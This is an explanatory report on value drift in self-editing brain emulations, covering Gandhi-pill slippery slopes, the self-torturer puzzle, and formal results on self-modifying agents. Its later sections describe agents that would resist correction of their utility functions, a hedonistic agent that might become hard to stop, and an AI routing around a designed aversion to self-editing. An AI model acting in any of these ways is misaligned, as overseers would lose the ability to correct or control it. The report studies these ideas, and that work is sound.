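# Value Drift in Brain Emulations That Edit Themselves

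## What is a self-editing brain emulation, and what would it mean for its values to drift?

A brain emulation, or upload, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one of a human being, but economists, philosophers and AI researchers have written about emulations for more than thirty years. They are interested partly because a mind running as software could do things a biological mind cannot, such as rewriting itself. An emulation might make a long series of small changes to its own mind, approve each one, and end up with values that its first version would have rejected. This problem is called value drift. With no human emulation to observe, people who study it rely on arguments, formal models and what happens to human beings.

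### Copying a brain without understanding it

An emulation matches the outputs of the thing it models by running the same internal causal process, at some chosen level of biological detail, while a simulation may match them by any means. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) follows Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) in drawing this distinction, and illustrates it with a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, a program that imitates a kind person's letters need not contain whatever made the person kind. An emulation of that person would have to contain it, so an edit could alter it.

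*If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1994), describes how someone might build a brain emulation. Researchers would first learn how small units of the brain, such as synapses or single cells, change state as they interact. They would then take a brain apart, record the state and connections of every unit, and run a model of the whole. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new computer language, which a programmer can do without understanding the program as long as she understands the language it was written in. If he is right, the first emulations could run even if nobody, including the emulations themselves, knew much about how their minds worked above the level of cells.

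### What running as software adds

Once a brain is software, its owner can copy it or save it. Hanson points out that two copies are identical at the moment of copying, then diverge as their experiences differ. A snapshot is a saved state of an emulation that can be run again later exactly as it was. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that emulations could afford to store one at least every five minutes of their own time. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon suggested saving yourself at peak productivity and rebooting from disk whenever you begin to feel different. She added that a Big Brother could use the same method to keep people's goals from changing.

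Hanson's typical emulation runs at a thousand times human speed, so it experiences a year in a little under nine hours. If it made a hundred edits to itself and lived with each for a month of its own time before making the next, it would finish in about three days. Friends or regulators running at human speed would have very little time to notice anything.

The last addition is access to the mind's own settings. An emulation would store as numbers much of what is chemistry in a living brain, and drugs and genes give some idea of what changing those numbers might do. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe a gene called COMT, which codes for a protein that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. A common variant of the gene is associated with better working memory. In an emulation detailed enough to include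 that protein, a user could imitate the variant by changing the rate of that breakdown. Scaling the response of one type of receptor would imitate a drug, and deleting a group of simulated cells would imitate surgery, though unlike surgery it could be undone by restoring a backup. The online wiki entry *Whole Brain Emulation* lists the ability to keep backups while experimenting on oneself among the advantages of being an upload. A self-edit is a change of this sort that an emulation chooses to make to its own mind, as opposed to change that comes through ordinary experience.

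### How far the work had come by late 2026

No human emulation exists, and nobody is close to making one. The largest brain map by number of neurons is of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that the map contains over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections and took a decade of collaboration. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. The largest human sample mapped in comparable detail is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, which is 0.00007 per cent of the brain according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Human checkers had fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

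A wiring map also doesn't show how the cells behave. To learn that, researchers must record them in a living animal, and no team has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any species' neurons at once, cell by cell. The summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) identifies the shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Ruohan Zhang and colleagues at the University of Warwick take a similar view in a review described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. They consider the harder task to be measuring one living brain well enough to know what to put in the model.

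The fruit fly shows what a map can and cannot do. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of over 127,400 fly neurons with just one adjustable number, the overall strength of a synapse. The model agreed with experiment on 91 per cent of 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. Shiu is also an author of the 2025 report, which gives this figure. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company he works with, put the model into a virtual body. Its *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) reports that the fly finds food, grooms itself and eats, but that a handful of the model's output neurons only steer controllers already trained to move like a fly. Learning, hormonal change and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

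That gap matters more for value drift than the size of the map does. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a forum memo of April 2026 written with an AI model's help, notes that most existing models leave the synapses frozen. A mind like that might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form memories or come to care about anything new. The rules by which synapses change over hours and days would govern what an emulation became after a year, and they are the part neuroscientists understand least.

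Several large projects use similar terms for something other than brain emulation. The computer models in The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions* cover 6,986 real people but divide each brain into just 90 regions. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) attempts to predict human brain activity from scans. Scientists plan to spend five years collecting the data, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Neither project would produce a copy of a person. Simulations near the scale of a human brain have run on supercomputers, but they used much simplified neurons and were tests of the hardware.

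The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* (May 2026) estimates that full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish are three to eight years away, and that a human emulation is a few decades away. One of the institute's researchers co-wrote the 2025 report, so the two are not independent opinions. Cost is another obstacle. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that mapping the 70 million neurons of a mouse would cost $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing, though software has been quickly reducing the cost of checking.

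### A known quantity that does not stay put

Some people who worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, would like emulations to arrive first. Salamon and Shulman begin by arguing that an AI designed from scratch could have almost any goals, and that most goals, pursued with enough power, would leave no room for us. Emulations would be a "relatively known quantity" because they would begin with human values. Salamon did not claim that this makes them safe, and showed a slide of soldiers marching when she made the point. But people know roughly what human beings are like, and could prepare laws and precautions before the technology came.

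Her other main argument is that emulation could allow much more time for AI safety work. Suppose one country or company is four years ahead of its rivals, as she said the United States was with the atomic bomb, and reaches emulation first. If it has enough hardware to run its emulated researchers a thousand times faster than people, they could do four thousand years of careful work on making AI safe in those four years.

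The memo gives reasons to doubt both the order of events and the speed. It estimates that AGI will probably come within five to ten years, long before anyone scans a human brain, and that a single emulation at ordinary human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 top-end AI chips. Since Hanson expects cost to rise roughly in proportion to speed, the thousandfold version would need millions of them. These are rough numbers from a forum post, but they suggest that the four thousand years would happen only much later. Emulations might still arrive after AGI, with AI doing much of the work of building them, and value drift would be as much of a problem for them as if they had come first.

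Even on her own assumptions, Salamon did not think emulation would be a stable end state. Emulated researchers could design AGI faster than we can, and groups of copies of one person might take over. A laboratory could also try variations on a brain, keep whichever worked, and copy it to all its machines at once. "Once you start editing, the brains can become inhuman fast," she said. She made the remark in passing in a short talk and gave no mechanism, but it identifies a weakness in the case for developing emulations first, which is that editing could remove the human values that make them desirable.

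Hanson expects far less editing. In *The Age of Em* he assumes that brains will still be poorly understood when emulation arrives, so nobody will be able to usefully reorganise an emulated mind beyond "a limited set of tweaks". He made a similar argument about humans in general in 1994. Evolution, he argued, improved the brain largely by leaving old systems alone and adding new ones around them, and people with a limited understanding of the brain would stay much the same inside. Salamon partly agrees, and compared the brain to spaghetti code, the programmer's term for code too tangled to modify safely. They disagree about how much trial and error could achieve without understanding.

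This disagreement matters less for value drift than it seems to. Even Hanson's limited set of edits is large, since his wage forecast assumes a thousand useful tweaks. An emulation's values could drift without a redesign of its mind if it kept adjusting the kinds of settings that existing drugs already affect and kept the results. Someone who changes a setting without knowing what else it affects will also get more unintended effects than someone who understands the brain. So if Hanson is right, editing would probably not make emulations very alien or superhumanly clever, but they might not go on caring about the same things.

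### Three ways for a value to change

A final value is something that a mind wants for its own sake. Money usually isn't one, because most people want it for what it buys, but the happiness of one's children usually is. Value drift is a change in final values that builds up over many steps. The term is neutral, so someone who gradually lost a prejudice would also have drifted. Endorsement is a mind's approval of a change to itself. Because an emulation could have many versions, we always need to specify whether the version before or after the change approves.

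An emulation might deliberately change one of its final values by editing it directly. For example, an emulation tired of envying a rival might turn the envy off.

An emulation might also change one of its values by accident, through an edit made for some other reason. People take SSRI antidepressants to feel better, for example, but the memo notes that these drugs also alter emotional processing. It argues that an emulation whose learning rules were slightly wrong would resemble a long-term drug user, recognisably the same person but with a different personality. The argument concerns construction errors, but a deliberate edit to the same rules should carry the same risk. Linssen and Koene add that effects too subtle to matter individually may interact strongly when combined. Their analogy is from genetics, where hundreds of genes each account for a tiny part of the differences in intelligence.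 Testing edits one at a time might therefore miss their combined effect, although nobody has shown that values behave in the same way.

An emulation could also change without any edits, through experience, as all humans do. It would have much longer to change than a human has. But Hanson thinks that minds become less flexible with experience, and that after a few subjective centuries an emulation would be too inflexible to compete with younger ones. He does not suggest that this would protect its values, and an emulation that could edit its own learning rules might delay the loss of flexibility.

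In practice the three would mix, which is most of the difficulty.

### One emulation, three edits

Take an emulation of a caseworker at a relief charity. She reads appeals for help and decides which ones to pass on for funding. She can change her own settings, and she saves a snapshot before each change.

Her first edit is meant to improve her concentration. She slows the clearance of simulated dopamine in her prefrontal cortex, imitating the COMT variant. Suppose it works, and she gets through more appeals in a day. She still wants the people who write to her to be better off.

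Longer days of concentration are dull, so the second edit turns down boredom. But boredom used to prompt her to see her friends and, once in a while, to ask whether the job was worth doing. She loses both habits without meaning to. Ordinary learning then adds to the change: after a year of rarely seeing her friends, she misses them less, and she has come to enjoy clearing the queue for its own sake. If she runs at Hanson's thousandfold speed, that year takes about nine hours of ordinary time.

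Now the appeals interrupt her. Some are so terrible to read that she has to stop. After the first two edits changed her, this looks to her like the boredom problem again, and she already has a way to fix it, so she uses a third edit to make other people's distress less distracting. If her employer had offered all three edits together on the first morning, she might well have said no. Competition could push her to edit herself faster if only the caseworkers who do so keep their jobs.

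Whether her final values have changed depends on what the distress was doing. If it was only a painful signal, and what she wanted for its own sake was for the applicants to be helped, then the third edit may leave her values intact and make her better at acting on them, as an experienced nurse may do more good because she isn't overwhelmed. But if being moved by their trouble was a large part of her caring, she has edited a final value while believing that she was adjusting her attention. Asking her won't settle it, because she would say that she cares in either case. Her behavior when helping requires a sacrifice and isn't her job would be more informative. For example, if the charity closed and a former applicant wrote to her privately, the first version of her would have answered, so a useful test is whether the edited version would too.

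Each version of her approved the next before it existed, and the last version is content with the result. But the first version approved only the edit for concentration. Someone could run the first snapshot again, show her the woman who now reads the appeals without stopping, and ask whether she agrees to that too.

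## Why might a mind refuse one large change to its values but accept a hundred small ones?

The caseworker accepted her three edits one at a time, though she would probably have refused them as a package. Two thought experiments about pills show how that can happen. Both use Gandhi as a stock pacifist who cares a great deal about people not dying.

### One pill

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) expect that Gandhi would refuse a pill he knew would make him want to kill people. *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an entry in the online AI safety reference Arbital, explains why. Gandhi foresees that if he took the pill, he would want to murder people and would do it, so more people would die. The later Gandhi might be delighted with this, but the earlier one makes the choice, and he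 wants fewer deaths. He would refuse even without any special attachment to his own character.

He does need to know what the pill does. Yudkowsky and colleagues make their argument conditional on a mind being able to predict the results of its own modifications, and they point out that an AI improving itself might have to make a million code changes in a row without one of them being catastrophic. Arbital adds that a mind could want to keep its preferences and still lack the skill to edit itself without disturbing them. The only safe course for such a mind would be to leave itself alone. (Whether a perfectly rational agent would always keep its goals is a separate question, and there are proofs about it.)

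### A hundred pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would make him want to murder. He is then offered $1 million to take a different pill, which would lower his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. He would still be a pacifist, and he could give the money to charity and perhaps save some lives, so he takes the pill. After that, he is offered the same deal again.

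Suppose Gandhi's reluctance to murder is measured on a scale from 100 down to 0, and each pill lowers it by one point. A reader of the post pointed out that Alexander must mean percentage points, because if each pill removed 1 per cent of whatever was left, a hundred of them would leave Gandhi at about 37, and he would never quite reach zero. A hundred pills would bring him to 0 and earn him $100 million. If someone had offered him all hundred at once for the same money, he would have recognised the murder pill and refused.

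At 100, Gandhi might decide after careful thought that five pills are his limit, because 95 is the lowest level at which he can be sure of still living by his ideals. He takes five and means to stop, but the Gandhi at 95 decides about the sixth, and he cares slightly less about pacifism. Alexander supposes that every Gandhi would be comfortable with a version of himself up to five points lower, but no lower. The Gandhi at 95 would then take five more pills, meaning to stop at 90, and the one at 90 would aim for 85. This would continue until a Gandhi at zero was killing people in the streets of Delhi.

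Every Gandhi in this story follows the five-point rule, but the rule sets the floor five points below whoever is choosing, so each pill lowers the floor by a point. If the first Gandhi had fixed the floor at 95 and all the others had respected it, the slide would have ended after five pills. Each pill changes both Gandhi and the standard by which he judges the next one. Alexander thinks real slippery slopes work like this whenever changing the rules also changes our opinion about how the rules should change. He suspects the Catholic Church reasons this way about tradition, since people who give up one old practice may respect the others less.

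How far Gandhi slides depends on how closely his floor follows his current values. In this report's own calculation, the floor starts at 95. If it drops by half a point for each point Gandhi loses, he stops at 91. If it drops by nine-tenths of a point, he stops at 59. It has to drop by about 0.96 of a point or more before he slides to zero. So a person whose standards loosened somewhat as he changed would lose part of his pacifism and then stop. Only someone whose standards came almost entirely from his present values would lose all of it, and the story assumes Gandhi is that kind of person.

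### A Gandhi who looks ahead

Alexander's Gandhis also predict their own behavior poorly. The one at 100 hopes to stop at 95, although he could have worked out from the five-point rule that the Gandhi at 95 will keep going. One reader of the post argued that Gandhi could foresee all of this, so deciding to take one step amounts to deciding to go all the way, and he should refuse the first pill. Alexander finds this odd, because a Gandhi at 99 would behave almost exactly like the original and would get a million dollars while giving up very little.

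Foresight leads to neither of these outcomes. The following calculation, also this report's own, keeps the five-point rule and the one-point pill but assumes that every Gandhi correctly predicts what all the later ones will do. Each therefore works out where he would end up if he took the next pill, and takes it only if that is no more than five points below where he is now.

We can solve this by starting at the bottom. Gandhis at levels 1 to 5 can slide to zero without falling more than five points, so they take the pill. The Gandhi at 6 knows that the pill would make him the Gandhi at 5, who will go to zero. That is a fall of six points, so he refuses. The Gandhis at 7 to 11 can therefore take pills knowing that they will stop at 6. The Gandhi at 12 would also end up at 6, a fall of six points, so he refuses.

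| Reluctance to kill | Where taking the next pill finally leads | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | takes it |
| 6 | 0 | refuses |
| 7 to 11 | 6 | takes it |
| 12 | 6 | refuses |
| 13 to 17 | 12 | takes it |
| … | … | … |
| 96 | 90 | refuses |
| 97 to 100 | 96 | takes it |

The pattern repeats every six points, so the stable levels are the multiples of six. A Gandhi who starts at 100 takes four pills, collects $4 million and stops at 96. He doesn't need Alexander's remedy of binding himself in advance, by an oath or otherwise. Whatever drop each Gandhi will tolerate, not just five points, one who predicts perfectly never loses more than that in total.

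The stopping point is fragile, though, because it depends on where the pills run out, more than ninety pills away. The Gandhi at 96 has no objection to being at 95. He refuses the next pill only because he has worked out, by reasoning up from the bottom of the scale, that he wouldn't stay there. If the pills ran out at level 3 instead of level 0, the stable levels would be 3, 9, 15 and so on up to 99, and the first Gandhi should take one pill rather than four.

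Gandhi could also slip. If he takes one pill by mistake at 96, he becomes the Gandhi at 95, who willingly goes on to 90 and stops there. One mistake therefore lowers him by six points, and sixteen would take him to zero. He may have time to make them all, because the offer may never go away. Suppose he is offered a pill every day, and whenever he ought to refuse he has a 1 per cent chance of giving in, which he never takes into account when deciding. He would reach zero after about 1,680 days on average, or a little over four and a half years. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would get there in less than two days of ordinary time. The 1 per cent is invented, but any steady rate of error would eventually have the same effect.

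The calculation also assumes that the pills don't affect Gandhi's foresight. In Mir-Montazeri and Kirchner's short story *The Tale of Gandhi and the Devil*, he sells a fifth of his goodness for a trillion dollars and sees where the bargains are heading only when the second offer arrives. He asks a student to hold him to refusing anything worse, then accepts the second offer anyway. Afterwards he tells the devil that if he had lost any more of his goodness, he might not have remembered why he should listen to his student. The story is fiction and isn't evidence about minds, but an edit that made someone care less about an outcome could easily make him less inclined to think about it.

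### What a slide to zero needs

A mind that would refuse the total change will therefore make it in small steps only if it somehow fails to see the whole change accurately. In the simplest case, it weighs each edit against a single annoyance without considering what comes next, as the caseworker did each time.

A mind may also accept small changes because it predicts its later self badly. Alexander's first Gandhi has a sensible plan to stop at 95, but he wrongly assumes that his later self will share it. People often make this mistake, but it should be worse for a mind that can edit itself, because such a mind has less reason to expect its later self to resemble it.

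The third reason, which seems the most likely one for an emulation, is that a step may change its values without the emulation noticing. Alexander's pills are accurately labelled. If Gandhi took a pill that he believed would help him concentrate, and it also removed a point of reluctance, he would have no reason to apply his five-point rule, however well he reasoned. If Hanson is right about how little anyone will understand emulated brains, most edits on offer would be labelled with their intended effects, and the labels could omit effects on values.

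Hidden effects alone don't make small edits add up to a large change. If a hundred edits each moved a value by one point, up or down at random, the value would typically end up only about ten points from where it began. To lose a hundred points, every edit would have to lower it. The caseworker's edits do tend to go in one direction, because she edits herself to get through more appeals, and anything that slows her down, including caring about the applicants, becomes a candidate for removal. An emulation that edited itself out of curiosity, with no particular aim, would probably change more randomly and move less far in any one direction.

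An emulation could also look ahead in a way Gandhi can't. It could copy itself, give the copy the edit, let it live for a subjective year and then examine it. This would correct much of the emulation's short-sightedness and might uncover some hidden effects. But the original would have to judge the copy by the original's own standards, since the edit may have changed the copy's opinion of the edit. The copy would also have to be offered the same further edits during that year, or its behaviour wouldn't show where the series leads.

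### Ruin without any change of values

A puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn suggests that Gandhi's changing values are only part of the trouble. In Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. Philosophy, et cetera's *Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes the device as having 1,001 settings, from 0 to 1,000, with steps so small that he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. He can easily tell distant settings apart, and some of the high ones are excruciating. Once a week he may try them all, then he returns to his own setting and decides whether to move up by one. Each increase earns him $10,000, but he can never permanently move back down.

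Suppose a man can raise a setting from 0 to 1,000, and each step brings him $10,000 and no increase in pain that he can notice. One more step always looks worth taking, but if he takes them all he ends up with $10 million and in agony, and would rather be at 0 with nothing. His tastes never change along the way, since he would make the same choice between any two settings whether he was at 0, 400 or 1,000.

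The answers may not fit together because preferences aren't always transitive. We usually expect someone who prefers B to A and C to B to prefer C to A as well. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) gives an example where this fails. The self-torturer might prefer setting 51 to setting 4 for the money, and 103 to 51 for the same reason, and still not prefer 103 to 4. Quinn thought most of us are in a similar position with food, cigarettes and idleness, since one more bite won't make anyone look fatter but a great many will.

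His advice was to choose an acceptable stopping point and stick to it. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains why the usual theory of instrumental rationality, on which reason serves whatever a person happens to prefer, cannot support that advice. The theory forbids giving up something that one would prefer to have, all things considered. At every setting below the top, the man prefers the next one and can have it, so the theory makes it irrational to stop at any of them. The theory and the advice therefore cannot both be right.

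Philosophers have tried to solve the puzzle in several ways. Orthodox rational choice theory requires transitive preferences, according to The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do?* (2009), so a defender of the theory could say that the man was irrational from the start. The article reports on a paper by Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, whose title connects the puzzle with vagueness and plans. That connection seems promising, since no setting marks the point where bearable pain becomes unbearable. White's *The Problem of Self-Torture* (2015) examines three approaches, the first of which concerns when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. If the man planned to stop at 30 and has learned nothing since, it is hard to see what would justify dropping the plan. Other philosophers accept that the next step is always best by his own preferences, but deny that he therefore ought to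 take it.

Reasoning backward would help him as well. Suppose he is glad to move up by as many as 50 settings for the money, but would rather stay put than go further. If he works down from 1,000 as before, he stops at 31 with $310,000, by this report's calculation. Both men ruin themselves by following the same sort of rule one step at a time, and both can avoid this by reasoning backward. Under that rule, the chooser judges each step from his current position, which he can do whether or not his wants change. The man's weekly trials also show that knowing the outcome isn't enough. He can feel exactly what setting 1,000 is like and still take the next step, because he never uses that knowledge to choose between whole sequences of steps.

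The two men differ most at the end. The self-torturer at 1,000 bitterly regrets what he did and would tell anyone at setting 10 to stop, while the Gandhi at zero has no complaint and would encourage others to take the pills. People who regret overeating or smoking give the rest of us some warning. But if small edits can change a mind's final values, the versions that have changed most will be the least likely to warn anyone, like the last version of the caseworker, who is content.

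### When an early decision changes the later judge

Lawyers know a version of Alexander's moving standard. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as a case where decision A, which you may like, makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. He thinks such slopes would be unlikely if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time for politics and each had one favourite policy, liking others less the further they were from it. Passing A would then not make an unpopular B popular. Real voters are short of time and knowledge, so they use shortcuts.

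One of these shortcuts is to treat the law as evidence of what is right. In Volokh's example, someone who knows only that peyote is an illegal drug might reasonably suppose that Congress consulted experts and banned it because it is dangerous. People may reason the same way about moral questions they find difficult, in which case passing A can change their attitude to B. Volokh calls this an attitude-altering slope. He cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43 to 57 per cent when respondents heard that Congress had already enacted them. That is a big effect for one piece of information, but nobody followed the respondents to see whether they went on to accept something further.

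Volokh suggests, while calling his suggestions unproven, that these slopes are more likely when people don't already feel strongly, when they lack a firm system of belief, when they trust whoever made the earlier decision, and when the question seems complicated. An emulation considering a change to one of its receptor settings would meet most of these conditions. Few people have strong views about receptors, the question is technical, and the emulation would probably trust its earlier self, who approved the last edit. Even if its final values hadn't changed, it might well think that since it allowed the last edit, this one must be all right too.

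This goes further than Volokh does. His definition concerns what others will do, and he sets aside the case in which supporting A leads you to support B yourself, though he thinks parts of his framework might apply to it. For a self-editing mind, the two cases are hard to separate. Gandhi at 95 is the same man as Gandhi at 100, but his values have changed, so he decides about the sixth pill as a different person would.

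Changed attitudes may not be the main danger, even in law. Volokh's leading example is the fear that registering guns will lead to confiscating them. He lists six ways this could happen, including a shift in attitudes and a series of changes each too small for busy people to resist. He finds only two fairly plausible, and neither requires anyone to change their mind about guns. Registration would make confiscation cheaper, because the government would know which houses to search, and it might also provide the legal grounds for searching them.

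The caseworker made the third edit partly because the second had made it easy to try. An emulation could miss this influence even if it watched carefully for changes in its own opinions.

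## Would a perfectly rational agent keep its goals fixed?

Alexander's Gandhi slides because he misjudges where each pill will lead him, and the caseworker drifts because she doesn't ask. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an influential argument that a mind that made neither mistake would leave its own goals alone, and other researchers have since proved a version of it. But the proof assumes that the mind chooses perfectly. A mind that falls slightly short could, at worst, lose everything its first version cared about.

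### Why changing a goal usually defeats it

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, expects almost all advanced AI systems to protect their goals from modification, whatever their design. His simplest explanation is in the transcript of a conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A system that makes its own algorithms more efficient benefits for the rest of its existence, so it has a strong reason to edit itself. But an edit that subtly altered its goals would last just as long, and would make it behave badly by its present goals. It would therefore study itself closely before changing anything. It would also work out exactly what its goals were, because its later versions will edit themselves too and can only serve its present goals if those goals are clear. Omohundro's example is an agent that loves books. If its goals were vaguely stored, a fault or an arsonist's suggestion could leave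 it wanting to burn them.

Goal preservation is the tendency to protect one's present goals because a mind with different goals would do less to achieve them. Arbital applies the same reasoning to whatever an agent builds. A machine that wanted only paperclips would protect that desire in itself and create only other machines that shared it. A mind is reflectively stable if it would choose not to change its own values even if it could. It keeps its values as a means of achieving what it values, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder because taking it would lead to more deaths.

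The argument assumes that the mind has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number, and that it picks the action with the highest expected number. Omohundro thinks advanced systems would become like this because other kinds of mind waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and a rival who noticed could exploit this. A self-improving system would look for such faults in itself and remove them.

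The self-torturer could make his preferences consistent by caring less about money or by caring more about pain he can barely feel, and he would become a different person in each case. So a mind with inconsistent preferences would have to change its values before it had a utility function to protect, and the argument for goal preservation doesn't help it choose which change to make.

### When a rational agent would accept new goals

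Even a mind with perfectly consistent goals would sometimes change them. Omohundro's talk lists three such cases, two of which he considers unlikely to matter. An agent could have the strange goal that its own stored goal read zero, and should then rewrite it. An agent short of memory might delete parts of its goals that it never expected to use. In the third case, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent adds a desire for costly revenge to its utility function, lets its enemies see the change, and as a result may never be attacked.

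*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a later paper from Omohundro's organisation, Self-Aware Systems, adds some less exotic cases. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to change its goals to promote a marketer's products. A system defeated in war would rather keep some of its goals than be destroyed along with all of them.

The paper treats these situations as rare and artificial, but an emulation could find itself in them quite often. Suppose the caseworker's employer will switch her off unless she accepts an edit that makes her care less about the applicants. If she wants only for the applicants to be helped, she should accept if her edited self would help more of them than her replacement would. Her reason for changing her values is the same one that would normally lead her to protect them. In a competitive enough economy, rational emulations might therefore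 give up their values a little at a time, choosing the best option open to them at each step. The argument for goal preservation still rules out changes that, judged by the mind's present values, would have worse results than leaving those values alone.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. At each step in their model, the agent acts and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. It can choose any utility function, including its current one. The environment then responds with an observation, and the next step begins.

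The agent values each step at between 0 and 1, and it cares less about later steps. The discount factor, γ (gamma), sets how much less. If γ is 0.99, each step counts for 99 per cent as much as the one before. The weighted values of all the steps can add up to at most 1/(1−γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. Everitt and colleagues score an agent by its first utility function, even if its utility function later changes.

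What happens to an agent in this model depends on how it forecasts. It may judge the future by its present utility function or by the one it will have at the time, and it may expect either its present self or its edited self to make later decisions.

Suppose a caseworker is offered an edit that would make her completely satisfied with any day, whatever happened in it. By her present values, a day spent reading appeals is worth 0.8 and a day spent ignoring them is worth 0.1 (these numbers are invented). After the edit she would ignore the appeals, because she would have no reason to read them. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, the three kinds of agent that Everitt and colleagues define would reason as follows.

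| Kind of agent | Judges the future by | Expects the decisions to be made by | Value of refusing | Value of accepting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the values it will have then | either self | 80 | 100 | accepts |
| Ignorant | its present values | its present self | 80 | 80 | doesn't mind |
| Realistic | its present values | its edited self | 80 | 10 | refuses |

The hedonistic agent wants to be pleased with whatever happens, so it gives itself a utility function that assigns every outcome a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues worry most about this agent because, after the edit, it might care only about surviving to enjoy that score and could be hard to stop.

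The ignorant agent has the right values but predicts its future as though an edit could never affect its decisions. It sees no difference between accepting and refusing an edit, so it may damage itself by accident. The caseworker in the original story made this mistake when she lowered her boredom, and Alexander's first Gandhi makes it when he expects the Gandhi at 95 to keep to his limit.

The realistic agent correctly predicts what its edited self would do and judges those actions by its present values. Everitt and colleagues concede that such an agent does well by its first utility function almost by definition. They then prove the more useful result that all its later versions do equally well by that function, however many edits it makes.

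The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the current version of the agent chooses perfectly by the first utility function and considers handing over to a successor that would choose worse after some possible observation. Because the agent gives every observation at least some chance of happening, handing over lowers its expected utility. Keeping its present self avoids that loss, so it doesn't hand over. Any successor it does accept must therefore also choose perfectly by the first utility function, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's own choice of successor.

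The agent can still make harmless edits, such as one that lets it think faster, and nobody needs to forbid or punish harmful ones. That is an advantage if Omohundro is right that an AI would look for ways around prohibitions. He suggests that if a designer made an AI feel sick at the idea of changing its own code, the AI would treat the nausea as a problem to solve, perhaps by building a second system to run the changed code.

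Everitt and colleagues also point out that this stability would be a problem if the designers got the first utility function wrong, because the agent would resist correction. If the designers meant it to learn better values over time, it would want to edit itself to stop learning. A realistic emulation would have the same problem. Its protection from corruption would only preserve its first values, mistakes included, and it would count any moral improvement on them as a loss.

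The theorem also assumes that edits affect the world only through the agent's later actions, and that its utility function neither rewards nor punishes it for having changed. This assumption fails for Alexander's Gandhi, who is paid a million dollars to swallow the pill. It would also fail for an emulation whose employer checked its settings and paid a bonus for approved ones. A realistic agent in that position would judge the money by its present values and might well take it, so the proof no longer shows that its values stay fixed.

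### What a small imperfection can cost

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model but considered four ways the agent could be slightly flawed. They wrote the size of each flaw as ε (epsilon), except for impatience, which they measured by comparing two discount factors. The agent might have slightly wrong values, meaning that its utility function is off by up to ε at any step. It might have slightly wrong beliefs about what will happen next. It might be too impatient, with a discount factor lower than the right one. Or it might have none of these flaws but sometimes fail to choose the best action.

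With any of the first three flaws, the worst possible loss is the same at the millionth step as at the first. An agent with slightly wrong values still chooses perfectly by those values, so by Everitt's theorem it will never edit itself into something it would consider worse, and it keeps the error it started with. If γ is 0.99 and its values are off by 0.01, it can lose at most 2 out of a possible 100.

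A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. Tětek and colleagues describe a world where a single bad event wipes out all value from then on. One action is perfectly safe and another carries a 2 per cent risk at each step, but the agent believes that both carry a 1 per cent risk. Each belief is off by only one percentage point, yet the agent may take the risky action every time. With γ at 0.99, it would then lose about two-thirds of the value it could have had. Their formula for impatience also allows large losses. An agent that discounts at 0.9 when 0.99 is right could lose as much as 87 out of 100. An emulation that never drifted could therefore still do terribly by its own values because it misunderstood its situation.

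Imperfect choice is different, because the possible loss grows with every step. Let t be the number of the step. Let ε now be how much total value the first version may give up, seen from the start, by choosing less than perfectly. Tětek and colleagues prove that by step t the agent may have come to lose as much as

ε/γ^(t−1)

of the value still available to it, up to the ceiling of 1/(1−γ), which is everything. With ε at 0.01, the worst case grows like this:

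| Step | Worst loss if γ = 0.99 (ceiling 100) | Worst loss if γ = 0.9 (ceiling 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 21 | 0.012 | 0.08 |
| 41 | 0.015 | 0.68 |
| 67 | 0.019 | 10 |
| 501 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 801 | 31 | 10 |
| 917 | about 100 | 10 |

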